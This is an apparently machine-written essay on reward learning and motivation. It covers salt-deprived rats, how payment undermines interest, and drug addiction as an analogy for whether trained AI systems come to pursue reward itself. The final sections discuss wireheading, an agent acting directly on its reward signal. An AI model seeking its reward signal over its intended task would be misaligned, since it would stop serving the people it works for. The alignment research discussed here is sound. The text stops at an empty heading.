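Mike Robinson (a different Robinson) and Berridge tried to make rats want something they had only ever disliked. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), they fitted 12 rats with a small tube into the mouth. Whenever one metal lever came out of the wall with its own sound, the tube then squirted water about three times as salty as the sea. A lever on the opposite wall signaled sugar water, and nothing followed a third lever. The rats' behavior didn't affect what they got. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

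The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe shortage of sodium. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so the rats had presumably never been in this state before. The next day the levers came out again, but no liquid followed. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached it and within seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. Over 80% of the rats also made "liking" movements at the salt lever.

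The rats did not taste the salt water again until later that day, when they mostly showed signs of "liking" it. Tasting it did not make the lever more attractive than it already was. Several days later, when the rats' sodium levels had recovered, the lever lost most of its attraction, although they had not tasted such strong salt water in the meantime.

Robinson and Berridge accept that earlier experience with the sugar lever may have helped the rats learn to approach a lever, but that would not explain why the rats ignored the third lever. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes suggests that the rats may occasionally have run slightly short of salt, eaten slightly salty food, and so learned that salt is good when they need it. He considers this less likely than an innate response but worth checking. Researchers could repeat the experiment with rats that had never been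 short of salt.

### Why a stored value gives the wrong answer

Suppose a temporal-difference learner with a learning rate of 0.3 gets a reward of −1 for each squirt of salt water. After 50 squirts, the value it stores for the lever is practically −1. The table shows how that value changes in the new state, first if no liquid follows the lever, as in the crucial test, and then if salt water follows and now gives a reward of +1.

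| Appearance of the lever | Stored value if no liquid follows | Stored value if good-tasting salt water follows |
|---|---|---|
| First | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Second | −0.70 | −0.40 |
| Third | −0.49 | 0.02 |
| Fourth | −0.34 | 0.31 |

Without liquid, the value rises towards 0 but never becomes positive. Even with liquid, the learner would have to taste the salt twice before the lever became attractive. A higher learning rate wouldn't reproduce the behaviour of the real rats, because they approached the lever at its first appearance, when the value is −1 whatever the rate.

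A designer could make bodily state part of the situation, so that the learner stored one value for the lever when it had enough salt and another for when it was short. But a rat that has never been short of salt has had no chance to learn the second value. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, make the more general point that the prediction error depends on the bodily state in which the animal learned, so it can't show how the value should change in a new state.

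### Adjusting reward for the state of the body

Zhang and colleagues proposed changing the value at the moment the animal meets the cue. They write the cue's incentive salience as

Ṽ(s) = r̃(r, κ) + γV(s′)

Here r is the immediate reward connected with the cue, V(s′) is the stored value of what comes next, and κ (kappa) is a positive number that depends on the body's current state. If the body is in the same state as in training, κ is 1 and the formula gives the ordinary stored value. Each appetite has its own κ, so a need for salt does not change the value of the sugar lever.

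In the simpler of two versions, κ multiplies the reward, so r̃ = κr. If a food cue has a reward of 0.5, hunger with a κ of 3 raises it to 1.5, and a large meal with a κ of 0.2 lowers it to 0.1. But this version fails for salt, because a κ of 3 turns a reward of −1 into −3, which predicts that rats short of salt would avoid the lever even more.

For cases in which something bad becomes good, Zhang and colleagues add the logarithm of κ instead:

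r̃ = r + log κ

With natural logarithms, a κ of 10 adds 2.3, so −1 becomes 1.3 and the lever attracts the rat. They rejected multiplying by a negative number because it would reverse the order of preference. Suppose a rat normally values weak, medium and strong salt water at −0.2, −0.6 and −1. Multiplying by −1 would make the strongest the best, whereas adding 1.3 gives 1.1, 0.7 and 0.3, which keeps the order. They argue that in real reversals, the option that was least bad often becomes the most attractive.

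The formula describes the change better than it explains it, because a theorist can choose whichever version and whatever κ the result requires. van Swieten and Bogacz (2020), in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, use a single rule instead, based on the body's distance from its ideal level, as in the homeostatic theory of reward. If m is the amount the body lacks and r the amount it receives, their definition of utility works out as

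U = mr − r²/2

One unit of salt is worth −0.5 to a rat with no salt deficit and 2.5 to a rat that is 3 units short. The same formula gives both the negative and the positive value, and physiologists can measure the deficit, m, independently.

Dopamine recordings don't fit the additive version well either. van Swieten and Bogacz discuss an experiment by Cone and colleagues in which rats learned that a cue predicted salt while they had enough sodium. When the rats were later short of sodium, their dopamine cells responded to the salt but not to the cue. Adding log κ should have raised the response to the cue as well. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens left rats' appetite for salt intact. Robinson and Berridge found much more activity in the region containing dopamine cells when rats short of salt met the salt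 lever, but their method could not show that dopamine caused the attraction. The evidence for the change in behaviour is therefore stronger than the evidence for Berridge's explanation of it.

### Whether the amendment saves RL

The amendment keeps the equation of temporal-difference learning but drops the assumption that the animal needs only a stored value. Dayan and Berridge point out that the animal can apply the right κ only if it knows that the lever predicts salt rather than sugar, and a stored −1 doesn't contain that information. The animal must also separate the immediate reward from later ones and know what is likely to come next. All this knowledge amounts to a model of the world. Dayan and Berridge conclude that the κ formula is a shortcut for a model-based calculation, and that nobody has yet worked out the full algorithm. Berridge co-wrote both papers, so this is partly a revision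 of his own theory.

A model-based RL agent whose reward function depends on the state of its body would show the same change in value, because it predicts salt and salt is now rewarding. Byrnes similarly proposes that the rat's Learning Subsystem predicts a salty taste whether or not the rat needs salt, and that an innate rule in the Steering Subsystem makes that prediction attractive when the body is short of sodium. Dayan and Berridge cite a finding that supports a rule outside the cortex. Rats without a neocortex still revalued what they had learned about salt when they came to need it.

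The experiment is evidence against model-free learning as a complete account of motivation, but not against RL broadly defined. It does limit Turner's account, in which reward strengthens the thoughts that came before it. Every previous encounter with the salt lever had ended in disgust, so this process could only have strengthened avoidance. The new motive came from combining knowledge of the lever with an innate need.

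The rats' chewing of the lever is hard to explain even if they were model-based agents. The lever was not salty, and pressing it had never produced salt. During training, the squirts had come wherever the rat was standing, so a planner that wanted salt had no reason to chew the lever. "Wanting" also tends to fade when a cue disappears, even though the need remains. Some of the rats' behaviour therefore seems to have been a built-in reaction to the cue rather than an action chosen for its results.

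Rats don't always adjust so quickly. Byrnes describes an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were later thirsty, they did not favour the lever unless they had already drunk sugar water while thirsty. Byrnes suspects the delay before the reward matters. These rats had to walk from the lever to the drink, whereas the salty squirt came as soon as its lever retracted. In a related experiment, rats trained while hungry kept pressing a lever for food when full, but did not go to collect the food.

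Dickinson noticed something similar in himself on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon, then drank too much wine and vomited. The next morning he went looking for more watermelon, and felt sick only when he got close enough to see it. On Byrnes's account, a stored value motivated the search, and a prediction of nausea took effect only when the fruit was near. This is one anecdote, and the controlled experiments used rats, but it suggests that people's immediate cravings and aversions may respond to the state of the body in ways that their longer-term plans do not.

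### Paying people for what they already enjoy

Activities that people do for their own sake pose a different problem. *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation* (Di Domenico and Ryan, 2017) defines intrinsic motivation as a spontaneous tendency to be curious, seek challenges and develop skills, even when there is no separate reward. If reward strengthens the behavior that earns it, people should do more of these activities when they are paid for them.

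In 1971, Edward Deci tested how payment affects motivation, using 24 students and a puzzle made of blocks. Each student came to three sessions, and in the second, Deci paid half of them a dollar for every puzzle they solved. During each session he left the room for eight minutes and observed whether they kept working on the puzzle. In the third session, the students he had paid spent less of this time on it than in the first, while the others spent more. The evidence for this difference was weak by the usual statistical standards.

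Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett reported a clearer result in 1973. They chose nursery-school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens and promised some of them a "Good Player" certificate for drawing. A second group drew and then received the same certificate as a surprise, and a third received nothing. One to two weeks later, the pens were back in the classroom and no one mentioned prizes. Children who had drawn for a promised certificate spent about 9% of their free time drawing, compared with 18% in the surprise group and 17% in the third group.

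A simple RL model predicts the opposite. Suppose the enjoyment of drawing gives a reward of 0.5 and a certificate adds another 0.5, so the learned value of drawing rises towards 1. When the certificates stop, the value falls back towards 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.3, it goes from 1 to 0.85 after one session without a certificate and to 0.745 after two. It never falls below 0.5, so children who had received a certificate should have drawn at least as much as the others.

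### The size of the effect and the dispute over it

Hundreds of experiments followed, with conflicting results. In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined many of them and concluded that the harm was minimal and mostly unimportant for schools. In 1999 Deci, Koestner and Ryan analysed 128 studies in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* and concluded that the harm was real. They reported effects as d, the difference between the averages of the rewarded and unrewarded groups divided by the usual spread between people.

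| What people received a reward for | Effect on free-choice behaviour | Effect on reported interest |
|---|---|---|
| Working on the task | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Finishing the task | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| Doing the task well | −0.28 | No significant fall |
| Praise or other positive feedback, with no prize | +0.33 | +0.31 |

If unrewarded people spend an average of 200 seconds on a puzzle, with a standard deviation of 100, an effect size of −0.40 means that rewarded people spend an average of 160 seconds. This is a moderate effect, and many individuals would not follow the average pattern. Rewards changed people's reported interest less than their behavior.

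Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, called Cameron and Pierce's analysis seriously flawed, partly because it combined interesting tasks with dull ones. People have little interest in a dull task to begin with, so a reward can hardly reduce it. For example, if reward has an effect of −0.4 in ten studies of interesting tasks and +0.3 in ten studies of dull ones, the average is −0.05, and the harm on interesting tasks seems to disappear.

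In later work, Cameron and Pierce's side separated the two kinds of task and still concluded that rewards are not harmful in general. But they found that motivation fell when the task was interesting and the reward was tangible, promised in advance and only loosely tied to how well people did, while praise increased interest. The two sides agree on much of the pattern and disagree mainly about how often those conditions occur and how much teachers and employers should worry. *Negative Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (2013) lists some theories in which external rewards reduce intrinsic motivation and others in which they can increase it, so we can predict little from the general idea of undermining without specifying the conditions.

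### A stopwatch game in a brain scanner

In 2010 Kou Murayama and colleagues looked for the effect in the brain. *Neural Correlates for Intrinsic Motivational Deficits of Schizophrenia*, a review, describes a task of this kind, in which 28 volunteers pressed a button to try to stop a stopwatch. In the dull comparison task, the watch stopped by itself and they then pressed the button. Murayama's volunteers had to stop the watch very close to five seconds. The researchers paid half of them for each success in the first session and paid nobody in the second. Between sessions, the paid group played less in their free time than the unpaid group.

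In the first session, the striatum responded more to success than to failure, especially in the paid group. In the second, this difference almost disappeared in the paid group but remained in the group that had never been paid for success. This suggests that the paid volunteers had come to find success itself less rewarding, and were not just saying what they thought the experimenters expected to hear.

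A larger experiment did not find the same drop. *The brain correlates of the effects of monetary and verbal rewards* (Albrecht, Abeler and colleagues, 2014) compared money and praise in 64 people. Money increased the brain's response to success while it was on offer, but the response did not fall below normal after the payments stopped. After praise stopped, the response was higher than before. Many more experiments support the behavioural effect than support this explanation of it in the brain. Brain responses may also be a poor guide to how much people enjoy a task. *Diminished neural responses predict enhanced intrinsic motivation and sensitivity to external incentive* (Marsden, Ma and colleagues, 2014) found that weaker responses in some regions were associated with more time spent on a task by choice.

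### How RL could explain the fall in interest

People do puzzles without pay, but paying them makes them do fewer later. Counting enjoyment as a reward would let an RL theorist explain the unpaid puzzles, and *Neurocognitive effects of interest on reward valuation and effort investment* cites an argument that interest and external rewards engage the same dopamine circuits. But this doesn't explain the later drop. If enjoyment and money simply add up, paid people should never do fewer puzzles than they did at first. The theorist could say that payment lowers the enjoyment, but that only restates the result unless someone can measure enjoyment independently.

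A better explanation is contrast. Someone who has come to expect a total reward of 1 from drawing and gets only 0.5 has a prediction error of −0.5. If people adjust their policies according to this error, they become less likely to draw for a while. This explanation implies that people should return to the activity eagerly and lose interest only after it disappoints them, which researchers could test by looking at the first minutes of free time. It also implies that interest should fall when praise stops, but the meta-analysis found the opposite. Under this explanation, the surprise certificates presumably did no harm because those children had not come to expect them.

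Contrast of this kind can't explain Murayama's result either. Suppose an unpaid success is worth 0.5, a failure is worth 0 and the person expects b. The difference between the two errors is

(0.5 − b) − (0 − b) = 0.5

whatever the person expects. A higher expectation lowers the response to both outcomes equally, whereas in the scanner the difference between them shrank. The theorist would have to add that the brain scales its responses to the largest recent rewards. If payment raised the value of a success to 1.5, an unpaid success would then count for a third as much as before, but the difference should recover as the payments recede into the past.

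Payment could also give people information about the task. Suppose a child is 90% sure that an activity is fun, and knows that adults offer prizes for 20% of fun activities and 80% of dull ones. By Bayes' rule, the offer of a prize reduces the child's confidence to

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69

A model-based agent that learned this would value the activity less. This explanation fits most of the pattern. A surprise certificate is little evidence of whether the activity is dull, because the child did it without being promised anything, and praise suggests that the child is good at it. The explanation fits less well for children who already know the activity well. A child who was 99% sure that the activity wasn't dull would still be 96% sure after the offer, yet Lepper and colleagues chose children who already liked the pens, and the children's drawing time fell by about half.

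On both the contrast and the information accounts, a payment's effect depends on what the person expects or believes, so an observer can't treat the payment as the person's reward in the RL sense. The information account can be tested by letting people see a coin toss decide who is offered money. They can't infer anything about the task from such an offer, so on this account it shouldn't reduce their interest. If interest falls anyway, the drop needs another explanation, such as contrast or Deci's view that people lose interest when they feel that a reward is controlling them.

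## Drug-seeking as an analogy for reward-maximising machines

Cocaine raises dopamine even without food, success or company. It therefore seems to offer a simple test of whether people maximise reward. If they do, far more of them should be seeking cocaine. Alignment researchers use the example to think about wireheading, in which an agent acts directly on its reward signal, with an electrode or a drug, instead of doing what normally produces reward. They agree that most people avoid wireheading, but give very different explanations.

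### Turner's argument from cocaine

Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it earns a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. In his pizza shop example, such a person would rather have the reward of eating than the pizza. The example also explains how people could turn out otherwise, because reward mostly strengthened thoughts that were not about reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* uses cocaine to argue against the view that RL must produce reward optimizers. If it did, people's own learning could force them to become drug addicts. Most people never become addicts, so RL can't guarantee that outcome for them.

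Such guarantees come from convergence theorems, which state the conditions under which an algorithm finds the policy that earns the most reward. Turner's example is value iteration, an algorithm that keeps a table of values and repeatedly recalculates each one from its neighbours. Suppose Omar can be in four places: at home, at an airport, in a foreign city or at a dealer's door. Each step he spends at home earns 1. Travelling earns nothing, and he can go straight home from anywhere. Taking cocaine at the dealer's door earns 100 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, each sweep through the table sets the value of every place to the best discounted total available from it, using the values from the previous sweep.

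| Sweep | Home | Airport | Foreign city | Dealer's door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 81 | 90 | 100 |
| 4 | 72.9 | 81 | 90 | 100 |

In the second sweep, the airport is worth 0.9 only because Omar could turn back there. By the fourth, the value of the cocaine has reached his home, where setting off is worth 0.9 × 81 = 72.9. Staying at home forever is worth only 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so he goes to the airport under a policy based on the table.

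Value iteration can do this because it is given where every action leads and what it earns. A learner without that information has to try the actions, and the guarantees for such learners generally require them to keep trying every action in every situation. If Omar learns only by trial and error, the value of staying at home climbs to 10 while the value of leaving stays at 0. If he explores by taking the step towards the cocaine one time in 100 at each of the four places, he completes the journey on one attempt in 100 million. At one attempt a day, that would take about 270,000 years on average.

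Turner points out that an agent that tried every action even once would soon kill itself, so sensible agents don't explore that way and the theorems don't apply to them.

In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir added a "drug" seed to the video game Snake. The drug gave a larger reward than an ordinary seed but made the snake grow much longer, and a long snake is more likely to hit itself. The agents began by acting at random 99% of the time, so they soon found the drug. They ended up eating slightly more drug seeds than ordinary ones, and scored worse than agents in a game where the drug seed did nothing. The small difference is not surprising, because the drug's reward was only 1.5 or 6 times that of an ordinary seed. By the researchers' own formula, it would have to be more than 55 times as large to guarantee addictive behaviour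 on a grid of that size. The researchers suspect that the agents had settled on a mediocre policy and that more exploration would have helped, even though exploration first led the agents to the drug.

Turner's argument shows that drug-seeking isn't inevitable, but not that it is unlikely. Many temptations are much closer than Omar's dealer. Turner accepts that people's love of delicious food is weak evidence for reward optimization, but says that most people don't organise their lives around it. He also thinks that most people, offered either pizza without pleasure or pleasure without pizza, would take the pleasure unless they needed the calories. If pleasure were the same as reward, this choice would count as reward optimization by his own definition. He doubts that they are the same, and the experiments on "wanting" and "liking" support him, but his concession complicates the pizza example.

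### Refusing a drug without trying it

Omar can learn that cocaine is rewarding without exploring, because other people can tell him. A planner could add this report to its model of the world and calculate the value of leaving home to get the drug, for example by value iteration. Incomplete exploration explains why a model-free learner stays at home, but people also plan, so it doesn't fully explain why Omar does.

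Byrnes's explanation depends on how a planner scores the futures it predicts. Suppose Nina correctly predicts that each week with her friends will bring her a reward of 5, and that each week on a harmless but completely absorbing drug would bring 10. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 per week, a planner that maximises reward compares totals of 50 and 100 and takes the drug. Byrnes's planner makes the same forecast but scores it by what it cares about now. If Nina cares about her friends and not at all about the drug, she scores a week with her friends as 5 and a week on the drug as 0, and she refuses the drug because she would come to value it only after taking it.

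For this reason, Byrnes calls wireheading an attractor. An agent that tries it will want to do it again, but an agent that hasn't tried it can foresee the change and stay away. He doubts that anyone can get hooked just by understanding how a drug works. He points out that exploring every option would include dropping an anvil on one's head, and that the foresight that prevents this can also prevent addiction. Turner similarly recommends keeping cocaine out of the crib until children can understand addiction. But Byrnes would soften Turner's claim to say that an RL agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. If a task and its reward always came together in an agent's early experience, the agent might come to want the task, the reward or both.

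Real cocaine is a poor test of this explanation because its harms give even a reward-maximiser a reason to refuse. Suppose the drug brings Nina a reward of 10 a week for four weeks and then only 1 a week, as debt and illness set in. The discounted total is about 41, less than the 50 from her friends, so a patient reward-maximiser would refuse too. But with γ = 0.5, the drug is worth about 19 and her friends only 10, so an impatient one would accept. Byrnes's planner and a patient reward-maximiser therefore differ only over the harmless drug, which the planner would refuse and the reward-maximiser would take.

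Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who previously studied dopamine as a cognitive neuroscientist, thinks that people do maximise reward, but badly. He considers a version of the harmless drug, the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary "experience machine", which would replace a person's life with a simulation of wonderful experiences. Most people say they wouldn't enter it. Herd suggests that people estimate future reward by imagining a few vivid outcomes and roughly averaging how rewarding they seem. The thought of abandoning relatives is so vivid and unpleasant that it outweighs many pleasant experiences that are harder to picture. He therefore expects more rational and capable people to maximise reward more strictly.

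Without that prediction, the word "badly" would let his theory fit any choice, just as the right planner could explain any of Maria's lunches. A critic replied that many very capable people do the opposite when reward conflicts with what they hold dear, and that any correlation would be too weak to make reward the aim of human action. Herd offered no experiment and said he was unsure how to test the question.

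Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, treats the brain's reward circuitry as the RL algorithm and the rest of the brain as the policy it trains. People identify with the policy, so when they say what they want, they describe the policy's goals. The policy knows that an electrode would produce enormous reward, but the much simpler reward circuitry can't take this into account until the electrode is in place. Someone who refuses to keep drugs in the house is using this foresight to stop the circuitry from changing what they want. Addiction occurs when the policy fails to foresee the consequences of trying something, and the circuitry then changes what the person wants.

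Gao concludes that we don't need a special human mechanism to explain why people care about the world, because the same factors determine whether people and artificial agents wirehead. One of those factors is how powerful the learning algorithm is, and Gao thinks a sufficiently powerful one would tend to find policies that wirehead. For instance, reward circuitry that could plan a little might steer people towards things they hadn't yet recognised as addictive. If he is right, people resist wireheading partly because their reward circuitry is weak.

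Refusing cocaine doesn't show whether people are RL agents. Someone arguing with Byrnes took it as evidence that learning within a lifetime doesn't fully explain what people care about, and that evolution must have made them care about real things. Byrnes starts from the view that the brain uses RL and concludes that RL does not make people want cocaine. To choose between these views, we need to know what happens to people and animals that have tried a drug.

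### How many users become dependent

*Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence* (Lopez-Quintero et al., 2011) uses a large US survey to estimate how many users of four drugs become dependent on them. The website Drug Policy Facts reproduces the estimates.

| Drug | Users in the survey | Dependent within ten years of first use | Dependent at some time in their lives |
|---|---|---|---|
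| Nicotine | 15,918 | 15.6% | 67.5% |
| Alcohol | 28,907 | 11.0% | 22.7% |
| Cocaine | 2,259 | 14.8% | 20.9% |
| Cannabis | 7,389 | 5.9% | 8.9% |

By these estimates, about four in five people who use cocaine never become dependent on it. The figures vary with the method. *Epidemiologic Analysis of Alcohol and Tobacco Use* describes an earlier US survey, which found that about 32% of tobacco users and 15% of alcohol users had become dependent. But that survey covered only people aged 15 to 54, some of whom may have become dependent later.

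Most drug users therefore don't behave as if one experience of a large reward had taken over their goals. This is compatible with Byrnes's attractor if a few doses change a person's values only slightly and the person can still foresee where more would lead. It is harder to reconcile with the simple idea that the most rewarding drug is the most addictive. Nicotine is only a weak reward in animal experiments, yet it has by far the highest lifetime rate of dependence. Cigarettes are legal, easy to buy and can be smoked at almost any time of day, so the opportunity to repeat an action may matter as much as the size of its reward.

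### Soldiers who left heroin behind

During the Vietnam War, many American soldiers used heroin. The sociologist Lee Robins and her colleagues followed up almost 900 returning soldiers. *Vietnam*, an encyclopedia entry on the study, reports that they interviewed 96% of those they had selected. According to *Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans* (2017), 34% of the soldiers had used heroin in Vietnam and 20% had shown symptoms of dependence. In their first year at home, 10% tried heroin, but only 1% became addicted again.

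That 1% is a share of all the men. Robins reported that, of those who had been addicted in Vietnam, about 5% relapsed within ten months of returning and 12% relapsed, even briefly, within three years.

Incomplete exploration can't explain this, because these men knew from long experience how rewarding heroin was. A planner that maximised reward might still have given it up if heroin at home was expensive, hard to find or likely to lead to him losing his job and family. A model-free learner could also have stopped, because it stores values for particular situations, and a high value for heroin in an army barracks may not carry over to home.

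Treatment may also have contributed to the low relapse rate. Points, a website on drug history, attributes it to treatment on demand, methadone, support from other veterans and the change of surroundings, but other accounts describe heroin treatment at the time as almost non-existent. Either way, the men's later behaviour depended on much more than the reward the drug had once given them.

### An error that learning cannot cancel

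A minority of users do become addicted, and the best-known RL explanation is that drugs corrupt the learning signal. Prediction errors normally shrink to 0 as an animal learns, but Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, proposed that a drug produces an extra burst of dopamine, D, that no amount of learning can cancel. Without discounting, his formula for the error is

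δ = max[r + V(s′) − V(s) + D, D]

The expression takes the larger of the two terms, so the error can never fall below D. Suppose one cue always precedes food with a reward of 1, and another always precedes a drug with the same reward and a D of 0.025, as in one of Redish's simulations. With a learning rate of 0.3, the values of the two cues grow as follows.

| Times received | Value of the food cue | Value of the drug cue |
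|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 4.67 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 8.42 |

The value of the drug's cue keeps rising because the error cannot fall below 0.025, so each dose raises the value by 0.3 × 0.025 = 0.0075. If the drug only added 0.025 to every error, without this lower limit, the value would settle at 1.025. After 1,000 doses, the agent would usually choose the drug over a meal worth 5, although the drug still provides a reward of only 1. Redish calls this behaviour irrational. The agent fails to maximise reward because it has learned to expect far more from the drug than the drug delivers.

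Redish thought it highly unlikely that values in a real brain would grow without limit. In another simulation, he made dopamine 1% less effective after each dose, which kept the values finite and led to similar behaviour.

*Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) reviews tests of the model's predictions. Later recordings found the two bursts of dopamine Redish had predicted, one at the cue and one at the drug, though in different parts of the nucleus accumbens. He had also predicted that every dose would make a drug more attractive. Marks and colleagues trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. The model implied that the remaining lever would keep gaining value, but the results did not fit.

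The model also predicts that Kamin's blocking effect should disappear when the reward is a drug. Even when one cue fully predicts the drug, the error would still be D, so a rat should learn about a second cue that it would normally ignore. In 2007 Panlilio and colleagues tested this with cocaine and found ordinary blocking.

Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014) argued in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor* that cocaine was a poor choice of drug for this test. Cocaine slows the removal of dopamine and tends to reduce the firing of dopamine cells, whereas nicotine increases their burst firing. They gave 134 rats either food or nicotine and measured learning by how often the rats chose a lever that turned on the second cue. With food, rats that already had a predictive cue chose this lever 59% of the time and the other rats chose it 69% of the time, which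 is the normal blocking effect. With nicotine, the figures were 57% and 55%.

This is weak support for Redish. Neither nicotine group clearly learned about the second cue, and without that learning, blocking can't be detected. The difference between food and nicotine was also not statistically significant. The seven rats that had responded most to the first nicotine cue did choose the second cue's lever 74% of the time, and Redish takes this as a sign that his model describes only the minority that become addicted. That is possible, but seven rats are too few to establish it. Dezfouli and colleagues (2009), in *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction*, instead changed the model so that long-term drug use raises the level of reward the brain treats as normal. Their version predicts blocking with cocaine.

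Gambling is a problem for any explanation of addiction that relies on a drug's chemistry. *Disordered gambling* points out that Redish's model seems to make drugs uniquely capable of causing addiction, and that tests of it in people have been equivocal. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, a 2026 review, suggests that unpredictable rewards might act like a drug, since a gambler's prediction errors never stop. However, if a machine pays out 1 on half of all plays and the gambler values each play at 0.5, the errors of +0.5 and −0.5 cancel on average, so unpredictability alone can't drive the value upwards as D does. The review accepts that the explanation also needs an account of motivation.

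### Rats that turn down cocaine

Rats will press a lever hundreds of times for a single dose of cocaine. In a common test, the number of presses required for each dose doubles from one to two, four, eight and so on, and many experiments have found that rats will press more times for cocaine than for sweetened water. But when Lenoir and colleagues let rats choose between a cocaine lever and a saccharin lever in 2007, the rats reliably chose saccharin.

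Redish suggests that the two tests engage different decision systems, with habit controlling the repeated pressing and planning controlling the choice. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* supports a simpler explanation. Cocaine is a stimulant, so a recent dose makes a rat press more vigorously, regardless of how much it values the next one. When the researchers added a ten-minute wait after each reward to let this effect wear off, the rats worked much less for cocaine and no harder than for sweet water, while their willingness to work for the water did not change.

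Social contact can also compete with drugs. In 2018 Marco Venniro and colleagues let rats choose between a drug and time with another rat, and the rats chose the other rat, even those that had shown signs of addiction. Delaying or punishing the social choice weakened this effect. *Preventive Strength of Dyadic Social Interaction* reports that four 15-minute meetings with another mouse, in a place without cocaine, abolished mice's learned preference for the place where they had received the drug. Four further sessions with cocaine restored the preference.

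These animals had already tried the drug, so foresight about an unfamiliar experience can't be the reason they turned it down. They may have found the alternative more rewarding, in which case they were maximising reward. But their choice undermines the assumption that a drug's direct effect on dopamine must make it more rewarding than any ordinary reward. However, Redish cites a study in which a minority of rats chose cocaine even when they had an alternative, and says that these are the same rats that will cross an electrified floor to reach it.

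### Stimulating the brain directly

Drugs have many effects besides releasing dopamine, so stimulating the brain directly with electrodes or light is closer to wireheading. In 2018 Vincent Pascoli and colleagues let mice press a lever that activated their own dopamine cells with light, and the mice learned to press it eagerly. When pressing also brought an electric shock, some mice carried on and others stopped. Those that carried on had a stronger connection between part of the frontal cortex and the striatum. Strengthening this connection in mice that had stopped made them press despite the shocks, and weakening it had the opposite effect. The mice's different responses to the same kind of artificial reward therefore depended at least partly on the circuits that turn reward into action.

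The human evidence comes from a few patients, most of them seriously ill. In the 1950s and 1960s the psychiatrist Robert Heath gave some of his patients buttons that stimulated different parts of their brains, in experiments that many people now consider unethical. Redish notes that the stimulation people sought most was not always the most pleasant. One patient most often pressed a button that left him frustrated. By his own account, he was trying to recall a memory that the stimulation seemed to bring him close to, though an observer counting button presses might have called him a reward-maximiser.

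In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode to relieve chronic pain. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and personal hygiene. She sometimes begged her family to limit her access to the device, then soon demanded it back. Her case is the closest to Byrnes's attractor, since she had not planned to wirehead before she got the device. But even she sometimes acted on other goals, as when she asked for limits.

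### What drug-seeking resembles

Addicted people often pursue drugs as a capable reward-maximiser would. Redish points out that someone who robs a shop to pay for drugs is making a plan, not repeating a practised habit. Drug users also respond to incentives. They buy less when the price rises, and they choose cocaine less often when researchers offer them more money as an alternative. People with addictions tend to discount the future heavily, and in Nina's example a low γ was enough to make the drug the reward-maximising choice.

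A learner with goals other than reward is a better model for people who refuse a drug they know to be rewarding, or who try to stop their later selves from getting it. For example, someone who expects to want the drug might give a friend their bank card on payday. A patient reward-maximiser might do the same if the drug would reduce its total reward. The clearest evidence for other goals would therefore be people refusing a safe source of reward. At present, that evidence consists mainly of what people say about imaginary machines.

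Other features of addiction fit neither model. For example, a smoker may sincerely plan to stop tomorrow and then smoke when tomorrow comes. People and other animals seem to discount a reward d days away by a factor of about 1/(1 + kd), where k measures their impatience. Suppose k is 1, a cigarette is worth 5, and a smoke-free day brings satisfaction worth 8 the day after. Ten days ahead, the cigarette is worth 5/11 = 0.45 and the satisfaction 8/12 = 0.67, so the smoker plans to abstain. On the day itself, the cigarette is worth 5 and the satisfaction 4, so the smoker smokes. Neither an RL agent with a constant discount factor γ nor an agent with a stable goal of staying healthy would reverse its preference in this way.

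People also seek drugs they say they don't value. Keramati and Gutkin (2012), in *Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict*, explain this with a hierarchy of decision processes, in which drugs gradually bias low-level habits while the person still places little value on the drug at more abstract levels. Science in the Classroom's *How cocaine addiction can change the brain* describes an experiment in which people with cocaine addiction relied more on habit than other people did and adjusted less when circumstances changed. This is hard to reconcile with the resourceful shop robber, unless addiction can affect planning in some people or situations and habit in others, as Redish believes.

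Turner needs the analogy to show only that a mind can learn from reward and still turn down a large source of it. People who refuse cocaine are examples, as long as they learn from reward in the relevant way and aren't just protecting their future reward. Addicted people are much weaker evidence for the opposing view that trained minds come to pursue reward itself. In Redish's model, they keep choosing a drug even when they could get more reward elsewhere, which a competent reward-maximising machine would not do.

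## What human examples show about trained AI systems

People who refuse a drug they know to be rewarding are evidence that a learner can have goals other than reward, but predicting what AI systems will pursue requires stronger evidence. The usual inference is that people learn from reward and mostly don't pursue it, so AI systems trained on reward probably won't pursue it either. The strength of this inference depends on how closely people resemble those systems in whatever determines a learner's goals.

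### How far people should shift the odds

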